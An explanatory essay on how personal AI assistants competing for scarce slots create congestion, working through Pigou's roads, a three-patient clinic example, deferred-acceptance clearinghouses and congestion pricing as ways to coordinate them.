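# Ways to coordinate many personal AI assistants: clearinghouses, prices, shared data and negotiation

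## What goes wrong when many assistants each serve one user

A personal AI assistant is software that acts for one user by searching websites, filling in forms, making bookings, buying things and bargaining over prices. The user is the assistant's principal, the term economists and lawyers use for the person a representative acts for. An assistant usually works for its principal alone and can't see what other assistants are doing. When many assistants go after the same appointments, apartments or jobs, their users as a group can end up worse off than if the assistants had coordinated in some way, even when each assistant does its job well. Economists have known about a version of this problem in road traffic for about a century, and traffic is still the easiest way to see how the loss arises.

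### What assistants do at the end of 2026

Assistants of this kind became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its assistant, Muse, on 8 September, and people in the United States downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks, according to the L.A. Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026). A user writes to Muse in an app or on WhatsApp, and Muse makes a plan and carries it out on its own virtual computer, where it opens a browser, fills out forms and may chase a refund or negotiate for the user. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) lists these uses and says Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

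By late October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. He also said that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. These are Meta's own figures, and the 10 million counts accounts rather than errands, so it is a better measure of how far Muse has spread than of how much people rely on it.

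OpenAI and Google sell or give away close equivalents. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its assistants, called dots, to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can watch several websites for apartments that fit a budget, or notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Google's version, a mode of the Gemini app called Tasks, would be free in six countries. For TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*, a reviewer asked Tasks for an oil change and a tire rotation in a single visit. Tasks found two service centers, suggested times that looked free in the reviewer's calendar, and made the reservation once the reviewer approved.

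That last errand is small, but a garage has a limited number of bays on a Saturday morning, and other people's assistants can try to book them too.

### How sensible choices add up to a loss

In 1920, the English economist Arthur Pigou described the classic case of drivers who each pick their own best route and, as a result, use a road network inefficiently. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits him as probably the first to note this inefficiency. In a version with round numbers, 100 drivers travel from one town to another every morning. A wide road takes 60 minutes however many of them use it. A narrow road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so 30 minutes if half of them take it and 60 if all do.

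The drivers know that the narrow road never takes longer than 60 minutes and takes less whenever anyone stays off it, so all 100 choose it and each spends 60 minutes. Economists call this an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

An even split would do better. If a share x of the drivers takes the narrow road, the average time in minutes is

x · 60x + (1 − x) · 60 = 60(1 − x + x²),

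which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it comes to 45. Fifty drivers then take 30 minutes and fifty take 60. Nobody is slower than before and half of them save half an hour. But the split does not last if drivers are free to choose, since anyone on the wide road could cut the trip to about 31 minutes by moving over, and others can follow until the narrow road is full again.

This happens because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others. When everyone takes the narrow road, each driver adds 0.6 minutes to the trip of each of the other 99, or about 59 minutes in all. Moving to the wide road would spare the others those 59 minutes, but it would leave the driver's own trip time unchanged, so the driver has no reason to move. This delay is an externality, a good or bad effect of a person's choice that falls on others instead of the chooser. Congestion is the loss that arises when more people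 or requests reach an option than it can handle well. Welfare is the total value people get from an outcome minus the costs of reaching it. Everyone makes the trip on Pigou's roads, so more welfare just means fewer minutes in total.

In 1999, Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring such losses by a ratio, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Papadimitriou named it the "price of anarchy" in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). For the two roads it is 60/45, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2002 that 4/3 is the highest ratio possible on any network where the delay on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic.

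The 4/3 bound assumes many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic. When each user makes up a sizeable part of the traffic, the limit rises to 5/2, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in 2005 (cited in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, 2020). The bound also assumes that delays rise gently as traffic grows. If delays can grow with the d-th power of traffic, the worst case grows like d/log d, which has no upper limit as d increases. With appointments, tickets and apartments, the rise is about as steep as it can be, because a request that arrives after the last one is taken gets nothing, so the 4/3 bound shouldn't be applied to them.

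The loss on a given pair of roads also depends on the amount of traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) plots the ratio of selfish to best average travel time for Pigou's roads as traffic grows. There is no loss up to half the traffic assumed above. The ratio peaks at 4/3 at exactly the assumed level, then falls back toward 1. With 200 drivers on the same roads, selfish drivers still average 60 minutes, while the best arrangement averages 52.5. Coordination helps most when an option is crowded and a large share of its users could still go elsewhere.

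A second example, which Dietrich Braess published in 1968, is closer to the problem with assistants. Two routes connect the same two towns, and each has one narrow stretch and one wide stretch with the delays given above. Drivers split evenly and take 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. Then someone opens a free, instantaneous link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. Each driver gains by taking it, so all of them do, and everyone now takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes, half an hour longer than before. The ratio is again 4/3.

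### What assistants change

Congestion is much older than AI. Assistants alter what a request costs, and they may also make people's choices more alike.

Someone who needs a plumber phones two or three. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that an assistant can collect and compare many quotes in parallel. An assistant can also open negotiations months early and keep many of them going at once, because it is limited by computing power rather than patience. The paper's main example of how this can harm others is the job market. When an assistant can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort, applicants send far more of them. Employers then spend more on screening and find it harder to pick the right person. They also lose some information, because an application that took an evening to write used to show that the applicant wanted that particular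 job.

Restraint by one user does not help when every other assistant sends many requests. Suppose 100 patients each need an appointment and ten clinics have eight free slots each. If every patient asks one clinic and the requests spread evenly, the clinics handle 100 requests and each patient has an 80 percent chance of a place. If only one patient's assistant asks all ten clinics, that patient is almost certain to get a place. If every assistant does the same, each patient's chance returns to 80 percent, but the clinics' staff have 1,000 requests to answer instead of 100. A patient who then went back to asking one clinic would mostly be giving up places to the others.

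Making requests easier also does good, which the example doesn't show because it spreads the patients evenly. In practice one clinic is full while another has open appointments, and wider search fills them. Shahidi and colleagues expect substantial savings from lower search costs, but they treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Their narrower claim about equilibrium seems right. It can be rational for each person to adopt an assistant even where the result is poor when everyone does.

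The other change is that many assistants may make the same choice. Nearly all assistants run on foundation models, large models trained on broad data that firms then adapt to many uses. Some providers build their own and others customize someone else's. Muse runs on Meta's Muse Spark, so its millions of users already share a model family. If assistants with the same model see the same data and get similar requests, they may well rank the options in the same order. Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, calls the result "digital stampedes." In his example, an assistant has an excellent plan for getting concert tickets when sales open at ten in the morning, but so do two million others. A more familiar example is a map app that recommends the same quiet detour to everyone and causes a traffic jam there.

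Suppose that, out of habit, 20 of the 100 drivers on Pigou's roads always take the wide road. The narrow road then takes 48 minutes, and the average over all 100 drivers is 50.4. A good assistant would correctly tell each of those twenty drivers that the narrow road is 12 minutes faster. If all twenty follow the advice, the narrow road takes 60 minutes, so they gain nothing and the other eighty each lose 12 minutes. The drivers' inattention had helped coordinate traffic by keeping the narrow road less crowded, and better advice removed that benefit.

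It is less certain how alike such assistants are. Chopra argues from analogy and offers no measurement. Even assistants running on the same model will give different people different advice if they remember each user's budget, commute and tastes. The sameness probably matters most when users hardly care which option they get, as with two equally good garages, because the assistants would then send everyone to whichever one the model happens to list first.

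### Three users and three appointments

Most of the differences between the proposals for coordination appear in a case small enough to solve by hand. A clinic has three open appointments, at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. Ana, Ben and Chloe each need one, and each has an assistant. The values below are points on a common scale, which you can read as the dollars each person would pay for the slot.

| | 9:00 | 12:00 | 15:00 |
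|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Ben | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| Chloe | 50 | 45 | 40 |

Everybody likes 9:00 best, but they differ in how much they mind missing it. Ana would accept noon, Chloe would accept any of the three slots, and the later slots are nearly useless to Ben, who perhaps has to be at work by ten.

The clinic serves requests in the order they arrive. Ana's assistant is first and takes 9:00, then Chloe's takes 12:00, and Ben's is left with 15:00. The total is 60 + 45 + 5 = 110. Each assistant got its user the best slot still open. But giving Ben 9:00, Ana 12:00 and Chloe 15:00 would bring the total to 40 + 50 + 40 = 130, the highest of the six possible assignments.

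The queue's total can be higher or lower than 110, depending on the order of the assistants. If Ben's assistant had been first and Ana's second, the same rule would have produced the best assignment. If Chloe's had been first, Ben's second and Ana's last, the total would have been 69. If the three assistants are equally fast, all six orders are equally likely and the expected total is 103. The total varies because a queue assigns slots by speed, which has nothing to do with how much a slot matters to the person who wants it.

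On Pigou's roads, no driver was slower under the even split than under the selfish outcome. But at the clinic, the best assignment leaves two of the three users worse off than the queue did. Ana loses 10 points and Chloe loses 5, while Ben gains 35. Ben could compensate them both and still be 20 points ahead, but only if there is some way to do so. Adding up the points also makes sense only if Ben's 40 points and Ana's 40 points stand for the same thing.

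### Four proposals and three tests

There are four main proposals for getting from 110 closer to 130. A central clearinghouse would collect preferences from all sides and compute a single assignment by a published rule. Pass-through pricing would charge users, or their budgets, for the congestion their requests cause, so Ana's assistant would ask for 9:00 only if the slot were worth the price to her. A shared data layer, a common feed of availability, demand or forecasts that every assistant may read, might show Chloe's assistant that the morning is crowded and that it could just as well try the afternoon. Direct negotiation would have the assistants trade offers under a protocol, which sets what messages they may send, in what order, and when an agreement binds. Ben's assistant could then offer Ana's something in return for 9:00.

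Loyalty is one test of which of these is acceptable, since a higher total does not settle the question. Ana's assistant works for her, so she has reason to feel let down if it gives up her 9:00 slot for a stranger and gets her nothing in return. She would have more reason if the company behind it also took money from the other side of the deal. Engadget reported that Meta plans to charge businesses fees on transactions that Muse brings about.

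Privacy is another problem. To find the better assignment, someone has to learn, in some form, that Ben can only come early. His reason may be medical or concern an employer, and he may not want the clinic, the other patients or the makers of their assistants to know it.

The test of legitimacy concerns who may set the rule, and therefore the aim it serves. Amazon blocked Muse from its site within two weeks of the launch, and told the L.A. Times that outside applications should respect a service provider's decision on whether to take part. Amazon was deciding only for its own store. A clinic, a city or a group of assistant makers that set a rule for everyone would need a stronger justification, and a majority vote among users might not provide it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe voted between the two assignments, the one worth 110 would win by two votes to one.

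## The case for a central clearinghouse

Since the 1990s, economists working on market design have built or repaired clearinghouses for young doctors, schoolchildren and kidney patients. Alvin Roth argues in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?* (2009) that a marketplace needs three things to work well. It must be thick, meaning that a large share of potential participants are there at the same time and ready to deal. It must overcome the congestion that a thick market brings, so that people can consider enough alternatives before they settle. And it must be safe and fairly simple to use, so that nobody has to deal outside it or hide their preferences to do well.

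The job market for new American doctors once lacked all three. Between 1900 and 1945, hospitals competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, until some students had jobs almost two years before they graduated. Roth calls this unraveling. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold information about students until a set date, but then the hiring happened all at once. If a student took time to reject an offer, the hospital often found that its next choices had already accepted other jobs. Hospitals therefore began to make exploding offers, which a student had to answer immediately, before hearing from anyone else. A user whose assistant takes the first open slot in case it disappears is in much the same position as those students.

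The medical associations responded with a clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which made its first matches in 1952. Students still applied and went to interviews. Then students and hospitals ranked each other, and a central office used the rankings to assign students to hospitals.

### Deferred acceptance step by step

The office's method turned out to be equivalent to a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published ten years later. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, sets it out in general form. For patients who each want one appointment, and clinics that each have several, it runs like this:

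1. Each patient's request goes to the clinic at the top of that patient's list. Each clinic holds the requests it ranks highest, up to the number of its open slots, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected patient's request goes to the next clinic on the list. Each clinic compares the new requests with those it is holding, keeps the ones it ranks highest and rejects the others, even if it had been holding them.
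3. When no rejected patient has a clinic left to ask, the process stops, and only then do the held requests become appointments.

The process always ends, because nobody asks the same clinic twice. With the 100 patients and ten clinics of the earlier example, it takes at most 1,000 requests. That many requests swamped the clinics' staff in the earlier example, but here a computer processes them using 100 lists, so receptionists don't have to answer any.

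The result is stable, meaning that nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their match, and no patient and clinic would both prefer each other to the matches they got. If Ana prefers another clinic to her own, her request must have gone there earlier, and that clinic must have rejected it for patients it ranked higher. A clinic only replaces the requests it holds with ones it ranks higher, so it still prefers its current patients to her. Stability matters because a patient and a clinic who preferred each other to their matches would have good reason to ignore the clearinghouse and make their own deal.

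There can be several stable matchings. Gale and Shapley proved that, as long as nobody is indifferent between two options, the procedure finds the one that every member of the requesting side likes at least as well as any other stable matching. So it matters which side makes the requests. Hospitals made them in the residency match until 1998, when the NRMP switched to a version by Roth and Elliott Peranson in which applicants make them.

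### The clinic with a clearinghouse

Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank 9:00 first, 12:00 second and 15:00 third, so their assistants submit identical lists. The clinic also has to rank the patients, and suppose it does so by order of arrival, which was Ana, Chloe, Ben. All three assistants request 9:00, and the clearinghouse holds Ana's request and rejects the other two. Chloe's and Ben's assistants then request 12:00. Chloe has priority, so Ben gets 15:00. The total is 110, the same as in the queue.

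Now suppose the clinic assigns slots in order of urgency, measured by how many points each patient would lose by moving from 9:00 to 12:00. Ben would lose 31, Ana 10 and Chloe 5, so Ben gets 9:00, Ana 12:00 and Chloe 15:00. This is the best assignment, worth 130 points.

The patients' lists were the same both times. A ranking shows that Ben prefers 9:00 to noon, but not that noon is nearly useless to him. When everyone submits the same ranking, the outcome depends entirely on the priority rule. If the clinic drew lots, the expected total would be 103, the same as for a queue of equally fast assistants. Drawing lots would at least end the race, since an assistant would gain nothing by being a second faster.

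So a clearinghouse can get from 110 to 130 points only if someone chooses a priority rule based on need and finds out who needs what. Asking the assistants isn't a reliable way to find out, because Ana's assistant could gain her 10 points by exaggerating her urgency. Rankings help more when people prefer different times. If Chloe liked the afternoon best, she would get 15:00 under either priority rule, without anyone having to know why she preferred it.

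### Who can gain from a false list

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that makes the requests, which means no patient can get a better slot by submitting a false list. Dubins and Freedman proved this in 1981, and Roth in 1982.

Boston's old rule for assigning children to public schools didn't have this property. It gave as many children as possible their family's first choice, then filled the remaining places from second choices, and so on. Where a school had too few places, children with siblings there came first, then those within walking distance, then those with good lottery numbers. But a child with high priority at a school could lose a place there to someone who had ranked the school higher.

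In the clinic example, Ben's assistant can exploit such a rule. With priority by arrival, honest lists again leave Ben with 15:00. But if his assistant puts 12:00 first, Ben gets it immediately, because Ana and Chloe both put 9:00 first. He gains 4 points, while Chloe gets 15:00 instead of 12:00 and loses 5. This doesn't work under deferred acceptance. The clearinghouse holds 12:00 for Ben only until it turns Chloe away from 9:00. She then gets 12:00 because she has priority over him.

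Roth describes how some Boston families put a lot of effort into this kind of maneuver, finding out how many places each school had and how many siblings would be entering kindergarten. Others knew nothing about it, listed popular schools where they had low priority, and often ended up with schools they liked very little. Thomas Payzant, then the superintendent, argued in a 2005 memo that a strategy-proof rule would reduce the harm to "parents who do not strategize or do not strategize well." According to Roth, this argument decided the matter for the school committee.

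Among assistants, a rule like Boston's would probably start an arms race. A good assistant would do the research that only some parents used to do, and users with the best assistants would have the advantage. Under a strategy-proof rule, an assistant needs only its user's preferences.

This guarantee can't extend to both sides. In 1982, Roth proved in *The Economics of Matching* that no procedure can always produce a stable matching and also give every participant a reason to be honest. In an example with two patients and two doctors, Dina prefers Dr. Moss and Eli prefers Dr. Reed, but Moss prefers Eli and Reed prefers Dina. One stable matching gives both patients their first choice, and the only other one gives both doctors theirs. If the procedure picks the matching the patients prefer, Moss can get Eli by declaring Dina unacceptable, which leaves the doctors' preferred matching as the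 only stable one. If the procedure picks the matching the doctors prefer, Dina can get Moss in the same way by declaring Reed unacceptable.

This has mattered little for hospitals, because the residency market is so large that a hospital can rarely gain by ranking students dishonestly.

The guarantee for applicants also has a gap, because it covers only people who act alone. Roth describes a case with three applicants, one of whom will end up with his last choice whatever he does. By asking for better places first, he sets off a series of rejections that leaves the other two without their first choices. If he listed only the place he is going to get, he would lose nothing and they would both gain, so they could pay him a little to do it. Strangers would rarely manage to arrange this, but a company whose assistants submit lists for thousands of users could do it much more easily.

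### The record with doctors and schools

The residency match is still growing. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted certified lists for 44,344 positions, and 79.8 percent of those applicants matched, according to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). NRMP (2026) announced that more than 93 percent of the positions were filled. Some applicants were bound to go unmatched because there were more applicants than positions, and a match can't create positions.

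The match has lasted more than seventy years, but that alone doesn't show that stability is the reason. Britain provides better evidence. After hiring unraveled there in the 1960s, the regions of the National Health Service set up their own clearinghouses. American medical journals had not described the NRMP's method in detail, so each region adopted a different one. Roth reports that the stable clearinghouses survived and most of the unstable ones failed. In Newcastle and Birmingham, students and the senior doctors who hired them would agree in advance and then list only each other. Because the regions also differed in other ways, Kagel and Roth compared Edinburgh's stable rule with Newcastle's unstable one in a laboratory, keeping everything else the same. The difference in rules was enough to account for Edinburgh's success and Newcastle's failure.

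Couples are harder to match because two doctors who want jobs near each other care about pairs of jobs, and then a stable matching may not exist. Experience with the algorithm in use since 1998 suggests that one usually does. Of the 1,258 couples who took part in 2026, 93.0 percent matched, according to NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026). Assistants would often face this problem, because many errands need two bookings that are only useful together, such as a flight and a hotel room.

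The best-documented reform of school admissions is New York City's. In *The New York City High School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth describe the system they helped replace. More than 90,000 students a year applied to up to five of over 500 programs, and the city sent out three rounds of letters with the schools' decisions. Only about 50,000 students got an offer at first, and 17,000 of those got more than one. About 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. Schools also appear to have hidden places from the city so they could later fill them with students they chose themselves.

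The new system began with students entering high school in 2004. It let them list 12 programs and used deferred acceptance to give each student a single offer. More than 70,000 got a school from their first list, over 20,000 more than the year before. The number assigned to a school they had not chosen fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of the change to the longer lists and the end of multiple offers, both of which a different central rule could also have introduced. But at least 3,000 more students than before got one of their first five choices, which longer lists can't easily explain. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, later estimated how much students valued different schools. By their estimate, the new system achieved 80 percent of the possible welfare gain between no-choice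 neighborhood assignment and the assignment that maximizes total welfare. That's impressive for a rule that uses only rankings, though two of the three economists had helped design it.

### Longer lists and faster rounds

Few markets use deferred acceptance, despite how well it performs. Shahidi and colleagues attribute this to the long rankings it needs, which take people a lot of thought to produce. Job and dating platforms use recommendations instead, and these tend to show everyone the same "best" options. The paper proposes that assistants write the rankings. An assistant could read a paragraph about what its user wants, add what it has learned from the user's past choices, and rank thousands of jobs. It might notice, for example, that a home buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. In slides for a talk on the paper, they add that many rounds of offers could take place in milliseconds.

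Both bottlenecks have occurred in practice. In New York, over 22,000 students used all 12 lines of their list in the first year, and a student who must leave schools off has to consider which ones are realistic. Employers of clinical psychologists ran out of time when they filled jobs by telephone, under rules close to deferred acceptance. They made offers from nine in the morning, and candidates could hold only one at a time, but the process ended at four in the afternoon, before employers had worked through their lists. Roth writes that this caused so much maneuvering that the profession adopted a central match in 1999. Assistants could have finished the calls in minutes.

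Still, the paper offers a forecast, and ranking isn't the only thing that takes time. Hospitals rank only students they have interviewed, and an assistant doesn't make an interview any shorter. If assistants make applying easier, hospitals may get so many applications that it becomes harder to decide whom to interview. Economists have this problem in their job market, where a department may get several hundred applications and have time for about thirty interviews. In 2006 the American Economic Association began to let each applicant send a signal of interest to at most two departments, and about 1,000 people used it in the first year. The association had not yet assessed the effect when Roth described the scheme, but because applicants could send only two signals, each would still help show where they were most interested, however easy messages became to send.

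### Objections and the designers' replies

Medical residents start work once a year, but clinics and garages take bookings all day. The designers propose collecting requests for a while and then assigning them together. The slides by Shahidi and colleagues list fixed windows and programmable holds among the arrangements that assistants make practical. With a hold, an assistant could keep one offer open while it waited for others.

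Kidney exchange shows the benefit of waiting for a match. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position, provided someone knows about both pairs. Before December 2004, the 14 transplant centers in New England had managed five such exchanges. Hospitals had mostly sent incompatible donors home, often without keeping a record. A shared database then let hospitals keep pairs on file until a match turned up.

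Waiting for the next run is fine for booking next month's check-up, but not for fixing a burst pipe. Splitting a market into separate runs also weakens the guarantees. New York ran its school match once to make offers that included its exam schools, and again after students had replied. A student could therefore get an exam-school place and miss a place that opened up later at an ordinary school they preferred.

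Participants may also deal early, before the clearinghouse runs. Stability gives them little reason to break away afterward, but beforehand they don't know what they will get. Gastroenterologists abandoned their match in the late 1990s, and offers soon went out almost two years before jobs began. When their professional organizations wanted the match back, hospitals worried that rivals would make early offers and that nervous applicants would accept. The organizations felt unable to stop such offers, so on the designers' advice they let applicants who had accepted one resign it and enter the match, which made early offers nearly worthless. In 2006, 121 of the 154 eligible programs took part in the match and filled 98 percent of the positions they offered in it. For assistants, the equivalent would be a right to cancel any early booking free of charge until the window closed.

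That remedy doesn't work on a large participant that can make good matches without the clearinghouse. Suppose a transplant center has two pairs who could swap with each other. If it enters both in the exchange, each might swap with a pair from elsewhere, which would make four transplants instead of two. But the exchange might match only one and leave the other patient without a kidney, so the center has reason to keep both to itself. Roth suggests guaranteeing a transplant to any pairs that a center could have matched in-house. He admits that surgeons find this hard to accept, because a child at another hospital might lose a place. A company whose assistants serve both buyers and sellers would face the same temptation to keep matches to itself, and would probably want a similar guarantee.

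Clearinghouse designers have less of an answer to errors that many assistants share. Strategy-proofness removes the reason to lie, but it doesn't help a user whose assistant is wrong about what they want. Suppose Chloe prefers 15:00, but all assistants built on one model assume that earlier is better. With priority by arrival, she gets noon and Ben gets 15:00, although both would prefer to swap. The matching still looks stable because stability is judged by the submitted lists. If millions of assistants make the same mistake, mornings fill up with people who would rather have come in the afternoon. The error can also affect other decisions based on the lists. New York, for example, has used its students' lists to help decide which schools to close or reform.

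The designers do offer a way to appeal. In the first year of New York's new system, just over 5,100 students appealed and the city granted about 2,600 of the requests. About 300 appeals came from students who had received their first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suspect the cause was bad information about new programs, or the difficulty of finding out what 13- and 14-year-olds want. But appeals deal with errors one at a time, and only when someone notices them.

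Finally, a clearinghouse makes everyone depend on one office and its software. The NRMP replaced its original algorithm just before its first match and documented the change poorly. Two decades later Peranson, whose job was to design a similar match, still thought the NRMP used the original algorithm. He recalled to Roth that the staff told him otherwise when he visited the office, but that he wasn't sure anyone knew what the programs really did.

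A published rule is a good remedy for that kind of confusion, because anyone with access to the lists can rerun the procedure and check for a patient and a clinic who would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. But a published rule doesn't help if the system goes down on the day of the match. Several smaller clearinghouses would limit the damage, and more than three dozen labor markets now run their own versions of the NRMP's algorithm. However, each would have fewer participants than a single large one. This is a serious problem for a kidney patient with many antibodies, who may need a larger pool of donors than any one region has, but less so for a clinic with three open slots, which can run the match again an hour later or go back to the queue.

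## The case for prices that reach the user

A clearinghouse that works from rankings needs somebody to judge how urgent each case is. With prices, if 9:00 costs more than noon, each assistant has to work out whether the earlier slot is worth the difference to its user, and Ben doesn't have to tell anyone why 9:00 is worth so much to him.

Three economists supplied most of the argument. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing people by the amount of the costs they impose on others, so that they take those costs into account when they choose. William Vickrey argued from the early 1950s for subway fares and road tolls that rise at crowded times and places. Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that prices give people the information they need to respond to scarcity. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody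 has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, an assistant in a system with such prices needs to know only about its own user and the current prices, not about other users.

### A toll on the two roads

On Pigou's two roads, an even split of the 100 drivers works best, and the right toll equals the delay that a driver imposes on the others. Each driver on the narrow road adds 0.6 minutes to every other trip there, or about 30 minutes in total when fifty drivers use it.

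Suppose that every driver values an hour at $20, so a $10 toll feels like 30 more minutes on the road. When n drivers take the narrow road, the trip feels like 0.6n + 30 minutes to each of them, while the wide road still takes 60. The two are equal when n is 50. If fewer people take the narrow road, somebody gains by switching to it, and if more do, somebody gains by leaving it, so the even split is now the equilibrium.

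Oddly, none of the drivers is better off yet. Half of them spend 30 minutes and pay 30 minutes' worth of toll, and the other half spend 60 minutes as before. The whole gain is in the toll money, $500 each morning. If the road authority divides it equally among all 100 drivers, whichever road they took, each of them is $5 ahead. If it wastes the money, the drivers have gained nothing. (In practice people value their time differently, so those in the greatest hurry come out ahead even without a share of the money.)

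New York has charged a toll of this kind since January 2025. Most cars pay $9, once a day, to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. In the first year, about 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone than expected without the toll, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects the money and spends it on public transport. That is the authority's own comparison, but a drop of roughly 73,000 vehicles a day is unlikely to be chance. The drop shows that drivers respond to a price, but $9 may not be the right price, since the toll is the same at six in the morning as at five in the afternoon, when an extra car delays many more people.

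### Prices at the clinic

The table shows each slot's value to each patient, minus its price, if the clinic charges 15 points for 9:00, 5 for 12:00 and nothing for 15:00.

| | 9:00 (price 15) | 12:00 (price 5) | 15:00 (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Ben | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 35 | 40 | 40 |

Ben's assistant requests 9:00. Ana does equally well at 9:00 and at noon, and Chloe does equally well at noon and at 15:00, so the clinic can give Ana noon and Chloe 15:00 without making either worse off. This is the best assignment, worth 130 points. Slightly higher prices, such as 17 and 6, would remove the ties, so the three assistants would choose these slots on their own.

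The clinic can find the prices without knowing anyone's values. It can start all three slots at zero and raise the price of any slot that too many assistants want. At first they all want 9:00. When its price reaches 5, Chloe finds noon as good as 9:00, and at 10 Ana does too. The three patients now want the same two slots, so both prices rise together until 9:00 is at 15 and noon is at 5. At those prices, Chloe finds the free afternoon slot as good as noon.

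The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism produces the same prices. Vickrey described a version of it for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended it in the 1970s. Participants report what each option is worth to them, and a central office picks the assignment with the highest total value. Each person then pays the loss that their presence causes the others, which is Pigou's toll calculated person by person. Without Ben, Ana would get 9:00 and Chloe noon, for a total of 105. With him, they get 90 between them, so he pays 15. Without Ana, the other two would get 85 instead of 80, so she pays 5. Chloe pays nothing because nobody else could make better use of her slot.

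This rule is strategy-proof. When the clinic assigned slots by urgency, Ana's assistant could gain her 10 points by exaggerating. To win the 9:00 slot under this rule, it would have to claim that the slot was worth more than 80 to her. Ben and Chloe would then get 50 between them instead of the 85 they could have without her, and Ana would pay the difference of 35 for a slot that is really worth 60 to her. She would end up with 25 points, instead of the 45 she would have had if her assistant had been honest.

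But everything so far assumes that Ben can pay. Suppose he has only 10 points to spend. He needs the early appointment as much as before, but he can't afford 9:00. At noon he would have 4 points left after the charge, so his assistant takes the free slot at 15:00, which is worth 5. Ana and Chloe move up to 9:00 and noon, and the total falls to 110, the same as with the queue. A price of 11 would also have excluded him. The prices led to the best assignment only because the amount each patient could pay matched how much the slot mattered to them.

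### When the user never sees the charge

A toll changes behavior only if whoever makes the choice takes it into account. A driver sees the toll on a sign and decides whether to pay it. With an assistant, a clinic may bill the company that runs the assistant, while the user pays that company a flat monthly fee. The charge is then not passed through to the user or the user's budget.

Suppose Ana's subscription covers whatever the clinic charges. To her, 9:00 is 10 points better than noon, so an assistant that follows her wishes will request it. If every assistant does this, the clinic can keep raising its prices and nobody will switch to another slot. The company might instead tell its assistants to save money. Ben's assistant would then have a reason to book him the free slot at 15:00, which would save the company 15 points but leave Ben 35 points worse off. A loyal assistant on a flat fee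 would have to weigh each charge as though its user were paying, but the user would prefer that it ignore the charges and the company would prefer that it avoid them.

Asking the user each time would solve this for a clinic visit, but not for small purchases. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, point out that software can easily make thousands of tiny payments, while a person would find approving each one unbearable. They also argue that flat fees generally suit assistants badly, because one assistant can do the work of a whole team around the clock. Shahidi and colleagues expect providers to try several ways of charging, including free assistants funded by advertising and subscriptions with usage fees on top. Only the usage fees leave room for a congestion charge that the user can see. Taxi and ride-hailing passengers in New York already pay the congestion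 toll this way, as a small extra item on each fare.

A budget is the other way to make prices reach the user. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, is preparing wallets that people's assistants could pay from. The Defiant reports that the owner would set an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment, and that a person would review anything odd, such as unexpectedly fast spending. Fortune (2026) adds that owners would fund the wallet by bank transfer, and that the money would become stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. According to Cloudflare's latest documentation, though, customers can only reserve a name for a wallet, which can't yet hold funds.

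A cap also differs from a price, because an assistant with $100 a week to spend has no reason to economize on the first $99 unless the user keeps what is left. An assistant may also exceed its cap when it does several errands at once, since it could check the same balance for each errand before paying for any of them. InfoQ (2026) notes that Cloudflare has not said how its allowance would handle this, and advises finding out before letting an assistant pay without approval.

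### Charges for automated requests

Websites have a practical reason to start charging bots. By early June 2026, bots made up 57.4 percent of the traffic to web pages on Cloudflare's network, according to PPC Land, though many were collecting text to train models rather than doing tasks for users.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began a trial of pay-per-crawl, which lets sites charge AI crawlers for each page they fetch. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) explains that site owners set the price and decide which crawlers have to pay. The service was still in private beta in December, when Cloudflare added a way for crawlers to look up which sites charge instead of finding out by trying, according to *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025). Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) reports that sites have been able to vary the price from one request to the next since June 2026. This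 matters for congestion because a site could in principle charge more when it is busy.

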